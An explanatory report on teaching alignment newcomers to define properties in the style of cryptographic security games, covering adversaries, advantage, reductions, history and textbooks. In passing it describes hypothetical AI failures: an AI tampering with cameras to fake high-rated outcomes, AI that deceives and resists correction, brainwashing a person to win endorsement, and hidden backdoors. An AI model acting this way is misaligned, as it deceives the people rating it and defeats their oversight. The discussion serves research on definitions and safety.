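# Teaching newcomers to AI alignment to write definitions in the style of cryptography

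## What a cryptographic definition is

Cryptography studies systems, such as ciphers, digital signatures and protocols for agreeing on a key, that keep working while somebody attacks them. A cryptographic definition states precisely what "secure" means for one kind of system. It specifies the system, the attacker and what the attacker may do, what counts as a successful attack, and a limit on how often an attack may succeed.

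AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, uses loosely defined words such as "honest" and "harmless". Some alignment researchers want newcomers to learn to define such words the way cryptographers define "secure", without first becoming cryptographers. Newcomers need a small vocabulary to do this.

### The parts of a definition

Phillip Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) opens with an example simple enough to show every part of a cryptographic definition. A pseudorandom generator is a procedure that stretches a short random string of bits, called the seed, into a longer string. Its users hope the longer string can replace truly random bits, which are harder to get.

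A definition starts with the syntax, which lists the algorithms that make up the system and their inputs and outputs, without any security requirements. A generator has one algorithm, a function G that maps an n-bit seed to a longer string of N bits. If n = 100 and N = 200, a function that ignores its seed and always returns 200 zeros fits this syntax. Rogaway accepts this on purpose, because you have to state what an object is before you can state what it is supposed to achieve.

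Correctness, which some authors call completeness, is what the system must do when nobody attacks it. A generator G only has to run quickly and return 200 bits, but for encryption, decrypting an encrypted message with the same key must give the message back. In *Teaching cryptography*, the first lecture of his Harvard course, Boaz Barak writes this as D(E(m)) = m for every key and message m, and notes that a "cipher" that outputs the message unchanged meets this requirement.

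The definition next states the adversary's powers. An adversary is any algorithm that tries, within stated limits on time and access, to make the system fail. Cryptographers also call it a distinguisher when its job is to tell two things apart. The adversary usually gets access through an oracle, a procedure it may call without seeing how it works inside. Rogaway describes the oracle as a button that gives the adversary one 200-bit string per press. The adversary may be built with full knowledge of how G works, and only the seeds stay hidden. Cryptographers trace this rule to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

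The security game puts these pieces in motion. It is a written procedure in which a challenger runs the system, the adversary interacts with it, and a rule decides who wins. The generator's game has two versions, or worlds:

- In world 1, at each press of the button, the challenger picks a fresh random seed s and hands over G(s).
- In world 0, at each press, the challenger hands over 200 truly random bits.

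The adversary must determine which world it is in. It can press the button any number of times within its limits. It then outputs 1 if its guess is the generator or 0 if its guess is true randomness, and stops.

The winning rule turns its answers into a score, the advantage:

advantage = Pr(the adversary outputs 1 in world 1) − Pr(the adversary outputs 1 in world 0)

Suppose the last bit of G's output is 1 with probability 0.75. An adversary presses the button once and outputs the last bit it sees. It outputs 1 with probability 0.75 in world 1 and 0.5 in world 0, so its advantage is 0.25. Against the generator that returns only zeros, an adversary that outputs 1 when it sees 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost 1. A reader who knows machine learning can treat the adversary as a classifier and its advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

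A small advantage grows when the adversary can press the button repeatedly. If the same adversary presses it twenty times and outputs 1 when at least thirteen of the last bits are 1, it outputs 1 with probability about 0.90 in world 1 and 0.13 in world 0, so its advantage rises from 0.25 to about 0.77. The definition should therefore state how many times the adversary may press the button.

Textbooks score the game in different ways. *Definitions!*, a set of lecture slides by Martin Albrecht, uses the absolute value of the difference, because flipping the answers of an adversary that is reliably wrong makes it reliably right. For encryption, the slides use another measure. The challenger tosses a coin to choose the world, and the score is the probability of a correct guess minus one half. The adversary that reads one last bit scores 0.125 on this measure, half its score on the first. In this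 report, "advantage" always means the gap between the two worlds.

If an adversary can win a game trivially, the fault is in the definition and not in the system. For example, if the challenger gave the adversary the seed along with the string, the adversary could run G on the seed, compare the output with the string, and beat every generator.

The last part is the bound, which sets how much advantage is too much and for which adversaries. In the concrete style, one of two that cryptographers use, G is (t, ε)-secure if every adversary that runs for at most t steps has an advantage below ε. Albrecht gives t = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 2⁻⁶⁴ as an example for a 128-bit seed. Both numbers matter because a fast algorithm might break a generator one time in three, even if breaking it every time takes 2¹²⁸ steps.

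In the asymptotic style, the seed length n becomes a security parameter, which the designer can raise to make the system harder to break, and G becomes a function that works for every n. The generator is secure if every adversary whose running time is at most some polynomial in n has a negligible advantage. Negligible means smaller than one divided by any polynomial in n once n is large enough, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n³ is not. The definition uses this threshold because an adversary can repeat an attack. Albrecht shows that if each of m attempts succeeds with probability at most p, the probability that at least one succeeds is at most m × p, and a polynomial number times a negligible one is still negligible. An adversary with a 1/n³ chance per attempt is likely to succeed after a few times n³ attempts.

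Rogaway, who helped popularise the concrete style, thinks it makes the theory more accessible because there are fewer nested conditions and there is less complexity theory to learn beforehand. The concrete style leaves the choice of t and ε to whoever uses the system. He also holds that the central idea, an algorithm trying to tell G's output from random bits, is the same in both styles, and that a little experience is enough to translate between them.

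### "Looks random" to whom?

The definition is useless without a limit on the adversary. An adversary with unlimited time can press the button once, run G on all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds and output 1 if any of them produces the string it received. Some seed always does in world 1. In world 0, the string is one of 2²⁰⁰ possibilities, and G can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them, so the probability of a match is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The adversary's advantage is therefore nearly 1, whatever G is. The attack works even if G's output is only one bit longer than its seed. The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) works through an example with a 3-bit seed and a 4-bit output. At most 8 of the 16 possible strings ever occur, so the search has an advantage of at least one half.

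So no generator looks random to every algorithm. The idea still works because the search takes so much computation. Albrecht estimates that 190 billion ARM chips, each running at 2 GHz for a hundred years, would perform about 2¹⁰⁰ operations in total, and the search has to run G in full for each seed.

If the limit on the adversary is too tight, the definition fails the other way, and bad generators meet it. The Ottawa lecture describes a procedure that outputs 8 bits, in which every bit and every pair of bits is fair. Statistical tests that look at only one or two bits at a time can't tell its output from random bits. But the second, third and sixth bits always add up to an even number. In truly random strings that happens half the time, so an adversary that adds the three bits has an advantage of one half. A generator with a 7-bit seed can produce such output by computing the sixth bit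 from the second and third. This generator is a separating example, which is a system, often contrived, that meets one definition and fails another. It meets the definition of being random to any adversary that reads at most two bits, but fails the definition that lets the adversary read three.

Barak concludes in *Pseudorandomness* that randomness is largely "a function of the observer". The same generator can look random to one class of algorithms but not to another, so "looks random" is neither true nor false until the class is specified. Under an adversary-relative definition, a property holds if no adversary in a stated class can violate it more often than a stated bound.

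### Reductions and simulators

Defining a class of adversaries does not show that any generator resists it. Nobody has proved that any generator is secure against every polynomial-time adversary. As Barak points out, if P equals NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), the brute-force search above becomes efficient and no such generator can exist. Cryptographers therefore prove conditional results by reduction, a proof that turns any successful adversary against a system into a solver for a problem assumed to be hard.

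A simulator is an algorithm that, without knowing the secret, produces what the adversary sees. Its existence shows that the adversary's view reveals nothing about the secret. Barak's *Foreword and Syllabus* describes an eavesdropper, Eve, and her alter ego, Lilith, who starts with the same knowledge but never observes the system. If Lilith could have learned everything Eve learns, Eve gained nothing by watching.

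### How the style arose

For most of cryptography's history, people trusted a cipher if clever people had tried and failed to break it, and many trusted ciphers were later broken. Barak credits Claude Shannon as the first to ask rigorously what secrecy is, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). According to Whitfield Diffie (2015), the paper grew out of a report Shannon wrote in 1945, which was classified at the time.

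Shannon's answer was perfect secrecy, which requires that seeing the encrypted message not improve anybody's chance of guessing the original. If the message is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, an eavesdropper who has the ciphertext will still guess right half the time. The definition sets no limit on the eavesdropper's computing power. Meeting it requires a key at least as long as the message, so two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in secret must first share a gigabyte of key.

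In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined security by limiting how much a ciphertext can help an adversary guess yes-or-no facts about a message, such as whether a playing card is red. Without seeing the ciphertext, an adversary can guess the more likely answer and be right with some probability p. Goldwasser and Micali said that an adversary has an "ε advantage" if the ciphertext lets it guess correctly with probability greater than p + ε, and they called a system secure if no adversary has such an advantage for any easily computed fact. Encryption that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext fails this test, so they made encryption random.

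Their journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), describes the result as a computationally bounded form of Shannon's perfect secrecy, which cryptographers now call semantic security. It also shows by reduction that any attack on the scheme would yield an efficient algorithm for deciding which numbers are squares modulo a composite number of unknown factorisation, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for centuries.

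The generator game dates from the same years, and Rogaway attributes it to Manuel Blum and Micali and to Andrew Yao. He warns that any account that credits one founding paper simplifies the history. In his thesis, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), Robert Sloan counted three very different formal definitions of security for public-key encryption, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Yao.

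Rogaway argues more broadly that definitions changed cryptography more than new algorithms, proofs or technologies did. His best example is authenticated encryption, which is meant to keep a message secret and show that nobody has tampered with it. Practitioners had wanted this for decades, but no definition of the combined goal appeared until about 2000. Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency released a scheme, which Rogaway broke in less than a day and three other researchers also broke right away. He credits the definition, since anybody who understood it could see what an attack had to achieve. He may well be right, but he had helped write the definition, and it is hard to separate its contribution from what he had learned in years of work on the problem.

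The wider claim rests on the testimony of Rogaway, an eminent participant in the field whose own work is largely definitions. His web page describes the paper as heavy in personal opinion. Others share his view. *Psst—It's The Definition*, a blog post on the Turing Award that Goldwasser and Micali received for 2012, says they won it mostly for creating the right definition of security. The award citation, which Albrecht reproduces, also credits them with new methods for verifying mathematical proofs. Rogaway's guess at the end of his paper, that definitions could do as much for other areas of computer science, matters more for alignment, but he says he has no particular evidence for it.

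### The learner

The newcomer knows some probability, has written some proofs, and may have worked in machine learning, but has not studied cryptography. Barak expects a similar background from undergraduates entering his course. They should be able to read and write proofs, have some familiarity with algorithms, and know basic probability and linear algebra, but they don't need to know how to program. Barak says that two facts supply much of the probability a student needs: n coin tosses produce any one fixed pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and 2⁻¹²⁸ is extremely small.

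By the end, the learner should be able to do definitional reasoning, which means proposing a definition, looking for bad systems it admits and good systems it excludes, and revising it. For example, a learner might begin by calling a pseudorandom generator good if each output bit is 1 with probability one half. A generator that prints its 100-bit seed twice meets this definition, yet an adversary that compares the two halves has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the learner then demands that no algorithm can tell the output from random bits, the definition excludes every generator, because a brute-force search over seeds can tell them apart. The next repair is to limit the adversary's running time, and the learner must then choose a number of steps and justify it.

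## Which parts alignment researchers find useful, and which they skip

Reasoning about definitions is only part of a cryptography course. Students also learn number theory, the design of particular ciphers, exact security bounds, and how to combine small protocols into large ones. A teacher with a few weeks to teach a newcomer to alignment must decide how much of this to keep.

The evidence on that choice comes from alignment researchers who have written directly about what cryptography offers their field, and from reading lists that others have published. A teacher can only infer from a list what its compiler values, because a compiler may leave out a book for many reasons. Neither the writing nor the lists measure what helped newcomers.

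### Failure stories come before definitions

Paul Christiano gave the fullest direct statement in 2021, when he described how he does research. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory. He wants a way of training AI that avoids "egregious misalignment", meaning AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He thinks of a training method that might work, then looks for a plausible story about how it fails, and rejects the method if he finds one. He also rejects a method if an AI trained with it could not compete with AIs trained without it.

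His first example is an AI that watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans whose videos would get high ratings. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Because a fake can look better than any real outcome, the search for high ratings leads the AI to a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show a pleasant scene that is not happening.

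Christiano then considers giving the raters AI assistants, which could point out consequences the raters had missed. In one of his stories this also fails, because the AI learned its picture of the world by searching over an enormous amount of video, and the assistants can't repeat that search or split it into pieces. The AI therefore has information about events off camera that the assistants can't get, and the tampering goes unnoticed.

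His third proposal was to search only for models of the world that a human can understand. He imagined an AI that describes everything in terms of atoms and learns a shortcut for reading its training data off the atoms, without learning any of the facts people care about. This story turned out to contain a contradiction, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. But he found no contradiction in a milder version, where the model is coarser than atoms but still alien to people, so he went back to changing the proposal.

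Christiano compares this way of working with the early years of cryptography. In his account, cryptographers began by telling stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and the stories gradually became definitions such as semantic security. He also gives the example of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their inventors used loose ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they had formal ones. He says cryptographers still go back to stories when they need a new definition.

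This supports starting a course with stories about failure, and it fits the work of Goldwasser and Micali, who began with facts an eavesdropper might guess about a playing card. But Christiano gives the history in a few sentences to defend his method, and he doesn't discuss teaching.

Christiano mostly keeps the goal fixed and changes the training method, while a learner practising definitional reasoning changes the definition. His approach becomes more like the learner's when no method seems to work. He then examines the failure stories more closely and may add an explicit assumption about the world, discarding every story that violates it. A cryptographer does the same by limiting the adversary to t steps, which rules out brute-force search over seeds. Students who use Christiano's loop should record whether they changed the method or the definition, since it is easy to rescue a bad system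 by quietly weakening the definition.

One commenter expressed the method's logic with quantifiers, the "for every" and "there exists" of a mathematical statement. Christiano wants to show that there exists a proposal such that, for every plausible world, the proposal is safe in that world. Swapping the quantifiers makes the claim much weaker, because the designer can then see the world before choosing a proposal for it.

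The commenter pointed out that the loop breaks the hard claim into two easier searches. The researcher keeps a short list of worlds and finds a proposal that is safe in all of them, then looks for a world where that proposal fails, adds it to the list, and repeats the process. Programming language researchers use this procedure to generate programs automatically. Another commenter noticed a similar habit in Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, who alternates between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists. A newcomer with a background in theory may therefore already know how to look for counterexamples.

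Newcomers are less likely to know when a counterexample counts. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked Christiano's method but said he could not apply it himself. The general worry that designers can't fully control what patterns of thought an AI learns, or how those patterns behave in new circumstances, seemed to him to defeat every proposal. Christiano answered that a counterexample must be a story that ends with something bad happening. He keeps adding details, such as what the AI learned and why that leads it to do harm, until he finds a contradiction or decides the story is plausible enough. He agreed that this takes judgment.

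A security game removes most of that discretion, because the winning rule fixes in advance what counts as a failure. If an experienced researcher has trouble judging failure stories, students probably will too, and writing a winning rule may be the most valuable thing they can take from cryptography. This is an inference from one exchange, and Christiano himself is less eager to formalise. He doubts that full precision explains why theory problems tend to be solvable, and he attributes some of theorists' impatience with vague questions to taste. He also concedes that nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a theorist can specify a graph on which an algorithm fails, by listing every vertex and edge. The Alignment Research Center has since written at least one full game, about backdoors hidden in AI models.

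Newcomers may also find this approach in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a guide to one type of research. Most of its content came from long conversations with Christiano, so its agreement with him is not independent evidence.

### Definitions that hold under pressure

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses an example from security in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). The essay explains to newcomers why some researchers work on agent foundations, the study of abstract questions such as what a goal or an agent is. It starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a stand-in for something people value stops being a good one once somebody optimises for it. In Wentworth's example, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes produces tiny, useless ones. When the planners reward total weight instead, it makes heavy lumps of steel.

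Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every definition must fail like this. In his example, engineers worry that a device's stray radio signal will leak what is going on inside it, so they design the device to have zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal signals. An adversary still extracts information from the radio signal by using fourth-order statistics, which involve products of four signal values. If the engineers had instead achieved zero mutual information between the radio signal and the internal signals, no adversary could have learned anything about the internal signals from the radio.

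A small case shows the difference. Suppose the device holds one secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and emits a radio pulse:

- If the bit is 0, the pulse has strength +1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each.
- If the bit is 1, the pulse has strength 0 with probability 3/4, and +2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each.

The average strength is 0 in both cases, so the pulse has zero correlation with the bit. The average squared strength is 1 in both cases, so measuring the average power doesn't reveal the bit either. But the average fourth power of the strength is 1 when the bit is 0 and 4 when the bit is 1. An adversary can read the bit correctly from a single pulse by outputting 0 when it receives +1 or −1 and 1 otherwise, so its advantage is 1.

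Mutual information catches this leak because it compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often the pair would occur if the two quantities were unrelated:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values x and y. It equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent. In the example it equals 1 bit, which is the whole secret. If it were zero, the pulse would have the same distribution whatever the secret was, and every adversary would have an advantage of 0, however long it computed. Shannon's perfect secrecy means that the sum is zero for a message and its ciphertext.

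Zero mutual information rules out every way of extracting the secret, not just the one that zero correlation rules out. A student strengthens a definition in the same way by replacing "no test of two bits can tell this generator from random" with "no algorithm in this class can". This similarity makes the example a good first lesson, but the example lacks much of what makes a definition cryptographic, such as a limit on computing time, an oracle and a small permitted advantage.

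Wentworth calls a formulation that survives this kind of pressure a "True Name". He believes the skill of finding one is so rare that most people have never seen it done. His test for a candidate is to show, by proof and by experiment, that systems that satisfy it also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

Readers raised several objections to the radio example. One, writing as TLW, said that nobody can confirm that mutual information is zero. Suppose two independent fair coins are each flipped three times, and both land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information estimated from those flips is about 0.92 bits, although the true value is 0, and no finite number of flips can confirm that it is 0.

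Wentworth replied that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. If a stand-in never differs from the true goal by more than ε, it can overrate its top option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε, so the option it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best. Goodhart's law causes trouble when a stand-in is accurate in familiar cases and far off in others. He also argued that engineers can design a device with almost no leak even if nobody can measure the leak of every device, just as programmers avoid infinite loops although no algorithm can detect all of them. TLW answered that programmers can read a program's code, while engineers only sample a physical device's behaviour.

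An adversary-relative definition answers part of this objection, because it allows the adversary a small advantage from the start. It doesn't answer TLW's last point. A proof covers a mathematical description of the device, and somebody still has to check that the description matches the device.

Another reader found a fault in the definition itself. Suppose the adversary can also measure how much electricity the device uses. The radio signal and the power use may each have zero mutual information with the key, yet together reveal it. For example, let the power use be a random bit, and let the radio emit 1 when the key bit and the power bit differ, and 0 when they match. Each measurement alone looks like a coin toss, but an adversary with both can work out the key bit every time. Requiring zero mutual information between the key and all the adversary's observations taken together fixes this,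 but the engineers still have to decide which observations to include.

A third reader used this gap to distinguish two mistakes. Engineers may overlook a channel, such as the device's vibrations, or they may know about a channel but underestimate what an adversary can do with it. The right formula protects them only from the second mistake. The reader granted that a human attacker might be able to exploit the remaining gap, and defended the formula mainly because it organises the engineers' thinking. It gives them proofs under stated assumptions and a place to look when an assumption turns out to be false.

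Teachers can use the radio example to show that one loose idea, leakage, has a robust formulation, but the example is not evidence that "honest" or "harmless" has one.

### What cryptography's failures suggest

Cryptographers have also published definitions and proofs that did not keep real systems safe. In a comment on Christiano's essay, a reader said this record had made them much more pessimistic about alignment and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. The commenter appears to be Wei Dai, whom Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his long-standing contributions to AI safety.

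In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai recalls an internship in the cryptography research department of a large software company, where his boss asked him to break a pseudorandom generator. Somebody in another department had invented it for a product, rejecting the standard advice to use an algorithm that had already survived many attacks. Dai extends that advice to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. One reader objected that the comparison needs more support, because a programmer who gives up on a home-made cipher can use well-tested libraries, and metaethics doesn't seem to have any.

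Experts have also had trouble proving that real systems are secure. In 1999 Lawrence Paulson published a machine-checked analysis of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and people have found a new way to break TLS about once a year since. Paulson thinks researchers still can't write proofs detailed enough to cover what happens in real systems. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that one way of combining encryption with tamper checks in TLS was sound, and in 2010 Kenny Paterson broke it.

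SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, shows how an attack can succeed even when the security proof is correct. Mihir Bellare and colleagues published a security proof for SSH's encryption in 2002, and Paterson, Gaven Watson and Martin Albrecht found an attack in 2009. Each SSH packet began with an encrypted length, and the receiver acted on that length before checking whether the packet was genuine. An attacker could send a packet a little at a time, watch when the receiver reacted, and so learn part of the message. The proof did not cover this attack because its security game included only whole packets.

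Christiano was unsure of his position on the question about pessimism, and said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where an analysis had gone wrong in subtle ways. In his experience, though, theorists can easily describe hypothetical attacks on practical systems, and the attacks go unaddressed because people give security a low priority. As he understood it, people don't expect a security proof to exclude every attack. He had written proofs himself that excluded large classes of attacks without trying to cover the rest.

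Christiano also made a prediction that a teacher could use. He expected that a layperson with a background in theory, such as himself, could fairly quickly describe attacks that the security proof for almost any deployed system does not exclude. He thought this sounded like a fun game and suggested SSH as a test. He guessed that somebody already knew of a material weakness in the security model for SSH, and the 2009 attack fits that guess, at least for the 2002 proof.

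If the prediction holds, students can practise on published definitions before they know much cryptography. They need to compare what the adversary may do in the game with what a real attacker can do, but they don't need to follow the proof or the number theory behind it. The record of failures gives them plenty of material and shows that even experts often leave something out.

In his last answer, Christiano wasn't convinced that the problems in cryptography and alignment behave alike, because cryptographers take a hostile adversary for granted while alignment researchers try to avoid creating one. *AI safety mindset* argues instead that configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it doesn't become adversarial puts much the same strain on designers as facing an intelligent adversary. A commenter on Dai's post compared dismissing strange scenarios to asking how likely water molecules are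 to decide to go through a hole in a ship's hull.

This disagreement matters less for teaching than it seems to, because a designer can put an adversary in a definition without believing that anyone is hostile. "No adversary in this class can cause a failure" means that the system works for every input or situation that an algorithm in the class could produce. Christiano's doubt does matter for the choice of class. If an AI will never receive a hostile input, a definition that requires safety against every efficient algorithm may exclude systems that are good enough.

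The same two people also seem to have argued about whether good work in cryptography is easier to recognise than to produce. The one who appears to be Christiano said it is, for ciphers, attacks and formal definitions. The other replied with the example of AES, a cipher that experts widely consider secure. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort spent learning to recognise a good cipher, including discovering the attacks it must resist. Nobody has proved AES secure, so people still can't fully recognise a good cipher. He added that cryptography is easier than alignment, and that philosophy might be a better comparison.

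The tenth is a rough guess. If it is about right, students need to study many ways definitions fail before they are likely to write good ones, and a course that goes straight to writing will disappoint.

Proofs can fail, but they still have advantages over informal methods. A proof rules out some categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others and on the proof's assumptions. Getting stuck on a proof can also point to a real attack. *A perspective on AI safety* makes this comparison for current AI systems, where methods for making a model forget dangerous information, or for blocking prompts that get around its safety training, can look convincing until an attacker adapts to them. According to the essay, cryptographers have often learned that even a sophisticated defence is hard to trust without a clear explanation of why it should work.

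### Concepts that may have no clean definition

Other doubts are about what alignment researchers want to define. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped create semantic security, was at first interested in using cryptographic tools to keep AI models from producing bad information, according to *Slipping past security targets* (2025). That requires a definition of "bad". When she looked up alignment, she found that it meant aligning AI with human values, and she said, "I don't even know what that means."

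Her remark concerns the winning rule. Goldwasser and Micali could define an eavesdropper's win as a better guess at some fact about the message. There is no agreed definition of a win for "aligned with human values", and describing the adversary's powers carefully doesn't provide one. A teacher should probably start with narrower properties.

Readers of Wentworth's essay argued about whether human values could ever have a True Name. One reader thought that the values are messy, and that any way of pointing an AI towards them would be too. Wentworth replied that a subject usually looks messy until somebody finds the right formulation. As an undergraduate he had been sure that biology was inherently messy, but he now thinks he was completely wrong.

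That did not persuade another reader. A person's preferences contradict each other and give no sensible guidance in unfamiliar situations, so "do what this person prefers" doesn't tell an AI what to do. If the designer instead asks for whatever the person will endorse in hindsight, an AI can satisfy that by brainwashing the person. Neither side had a decisive argument, but the brainwashing objection is an example of definitional reasoning, because it identifies what the vocabulary of cryptographic games calls a trivial win. Definitional reasoning is therefore useful even to people who doubt that a final definition exists.

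Researchers who work closer to practice are concerned instead that theory can do less for deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind current AI models, than for cryptography. In a separate exchange, a safety researcher argued this in reply to a commenter who had said that cryptographers have greatly improved computer security by aiming for guarantees under stated assumptions. The researcher agreed that cryptography allows rigorous proofs, and also pointed out that encryption alone doesn't protect information, because somebody still has to keep the keys private.

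The argument about deep learning is a reason not to spend most of a course on proofs. It is a weaker reason to skip definitions, because anyone measuring how often a model fails also has to define failure.

### What one reading list leaves out

Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which uses the mathematical theory of machine learning to study alignment. She published a self-study list for people who want to contribute, and it includes no cryptography textbooks. She uses the list with the newcomers she mentors in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

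The nearest entry is Oded Goldreich's *Computational Complexity: A Conceptual Perspective*. Kosoy especially recommends chapters 1, 2, 5 and 10, which cover the basics, P and NP, computation with limited memory, and problems where an approximate or typical-case solution is enough. The chapters closest to cryptography are 7 to 9, on the uses of hard problems, pseudorandom generators and probabilistic proofs. She does not single out these chapters or the book's appendix on the foundations of cryptography.

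Her list does teach some of the same habits through other subjects. Chapter 2 of Goldreich includes reductions between problems, although these are simpler than the reductions in security proofs. The chapter she recommends from Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory* defines mutual information, which a reader needs for Wentworth's radio example.

Several entries concern regret, the gap between what a learning algorithm earns and what the best strategy would have earned. Under a typical regret bound, the gap stays below a stated amount for every environment in a stated class. This has nearly the same form as an adversary-relative definition, with environments in place of adversaries. Kosoy also recommends the part of Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* where an adversary chooses the rewards.

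A student who works through this list could therefore learn to reason about worst cases and stated classes without reading a cryptography book, but would get less practice with oracles, simulators, and games in which the adversary must tell two worlds apart.

Kosoy compiled the list for her own research agenda, not for alignment in general, and she calls it flawed. She warns that many entries may not be the best sources on their topics and that she has not read all of them cover to cover. The list therefore does not show that she considers cryptography useless.

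### Topic by topic

The table matches this evidence to the topics a teacher has to choose from. "Direct" means the person made the point about the topic itself or an informal version of it. "Inferred" means the point follows only indirectly from a remark or recommendation. A topic's absence from Kosoy's list does not count as a judgement on it.

The sample is very small, with six named researchers, a few forum commenters, two essays and one reading list. Christiano accounts for more of the table than anyone else. None of these people was discussing what a newcomer should study.

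The evidence best supports spending the most time on games and the order of quantifiers, starting from informal stories about failure. There is no evidence for or against teaching number theory and protocol composition, so a teacher who drops them has to justify that by the needs of the course, not by what alignment researchers recommend.

| Topic | Who treats it as useful, and why | Who treats it as dispensable, and why |
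|---|---|---|
| Games | Christiano: stories about how a secret leaks were the starting point for security definitions, and he finds flaws in his own proposals with similar stories (direct) | Christiano: problems in theory can be soluble without full precision, so a formal game may be able to wait (inferred) |
| Quantifier order | A commenter on Christiano's essay: the aim is one proposal that is safe in every plausible world (direct). Kosoy: she recommends work on regret bounds, which cover every environment in a class (inferred) | |
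| Reductions | Kosoy: she recommends a chapter that teaches a simpler kind (inferred) | Christiano: he does not expect to end up with a proof of safety (inferred) |
| Simulation | Christiano: zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on simulators, show how a loose idea of "learning" became a definition (inferred) | |
| Number theory | | |
| Particular ciphers | The questioner who appears to be Dai: most of the effort behind AES went into learning what makes a cipher good (inferred) | |
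| Exact security bounds | Christiano: it matters whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, though this concerns cost and not attacks (inferred) | |
| Protocol composition | | |

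## Choosing a textbook, lecture notes or a course

Most cryptography textbooks present finished definitions and spend most of their pages on schemes that meet them. Failed drafts of definitions are more useful to a newcomer to alignment, because the skill is seeing why an early version doesn't work. Few of the standard texts show many drafts, and those that do usually give them only a section or two. A teacher will probably do better to combine parts of several texts than to assign a whole one.

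The texts also differ in how much background they require. MIT (2022) assumed that students in its introductory graduate course were fluent in algorithms, complexity theory and discrete probability, and could comfortably write proofs from the first lecture. MIT (2021) listed supplementary reading that ranged from an undergraduate textbook to Oded Goldreich's demanding *Foundations of Cryptography*, so a book's inclusion on such a list doesn't mean that a beginner can use it.

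### What each text teaches

Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* is the textbook that Barak (2016) recommended for his Harvard cryptography course, though he followed it only loosely. Its first chapter has a very good short lesson in definitional reasoning. Katz and Lindell ask what secure encryption should mean, and they reject several answers:

- No attacker can recover the key. A cipher that ignores its key and sends the message unencrypted meets this definition.
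- No attacker can recover the whole message. A cipher that hides only the last tenth of the message meets it.
- No attacker can recover any single character. A cipher could meet this and still reveal whether a salary is above $100,000.

The book settles on the requirement that a ciphertext should add nothing to what the attacker already knows. It also divides a definition into a security guarantee and a threat model, which states the attacker's powers. The rest is mostly about building schemes and proving them secure. Readers need some probability and comfort with proofs, but no number theory for the early chapters on encryption.

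Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway's lecture notes, also titled *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2005), contain a similar discussion in the chapter on symmetric encryption, in which both parties share one key. Like this report, the notes use the concrete style and score an adversary by the gap between two worlds, so readers won't have to convert anything. The other chapters mainly cover particular tools, such as block ciphers and hash functions.

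Goldreich's *Foundations of Cryptography* explains in more depth than most textbooks why a definition has the form it has, and it often compares alternatives. It is also the hardest text here for a newcomer, because it assumes familiarity with complexity theory. The first volume covers one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert), pseudorandomness and zero-knowledge proofs. Encryption comes only in the second volume, so a newcomer who reads in order may give up before reaching it.

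Rafael Pass and Abhi Shelat's *A Course in Cryptography* (2010) is a much shorter set of free notes at about the same mathematical level. A good reason to pick it up is the chapter on knowledge, which uses simulators to explain when somebody learns something new from a message. One complication is that the adversaries in the notes are usually "non-uniform", meaning that an adversary may carry a different piece of built-in advice for each value of the security parameter.

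Barak's *An Intensive Introduction to Cryptography* grew out of his Harvard course and moves fast. In 2016 he covered perfect secrecy in the first lecture, computational secrecy in the second, and chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the adversary can also get messages decrypted, in the sixth. Zero-knowledge proofs came in the fourteenth, and later lectures covered computing on encrypted data, quantum computing and program obfuscation. A newcomer can stop after the sixth lecture and come back for the fourteenth.

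Dan Boneh and Victor Shoup's *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* is a long free book about schemes, many of them in everyday use. Its definitions are careful "attack games", and its sections are easy to assign separately. For example, a Georgia Tech course on secure computation assigned section 3.1 for pseudorandom generators and section 3.11 for indistinguishability. Students who also use Goldreich's book will find two different definitions of "semantic security", because Boneh and Shoup define it by a game in which an adversary tries to tell two worlds apart, while Goldreich defines it with a simulator.

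*The Joy of Cryptography* (Rosulek, 2026) teaches provable security to undergraduates through short pieces of pseudocode. The publisher describes the new edition as suitable for anyone with a small amount of programming experience, which is less than the other books require. The MIT Press hardback has 704 pages. The free 2021 draft has 286, and a teacher with little time may prefer it, even though Oregon State University's open edition is now archived and will not be updated. Its security definitions all use one simplified game-based style, so a student learns the format once, and chapter 2 includes a lesson on how to write a definition.

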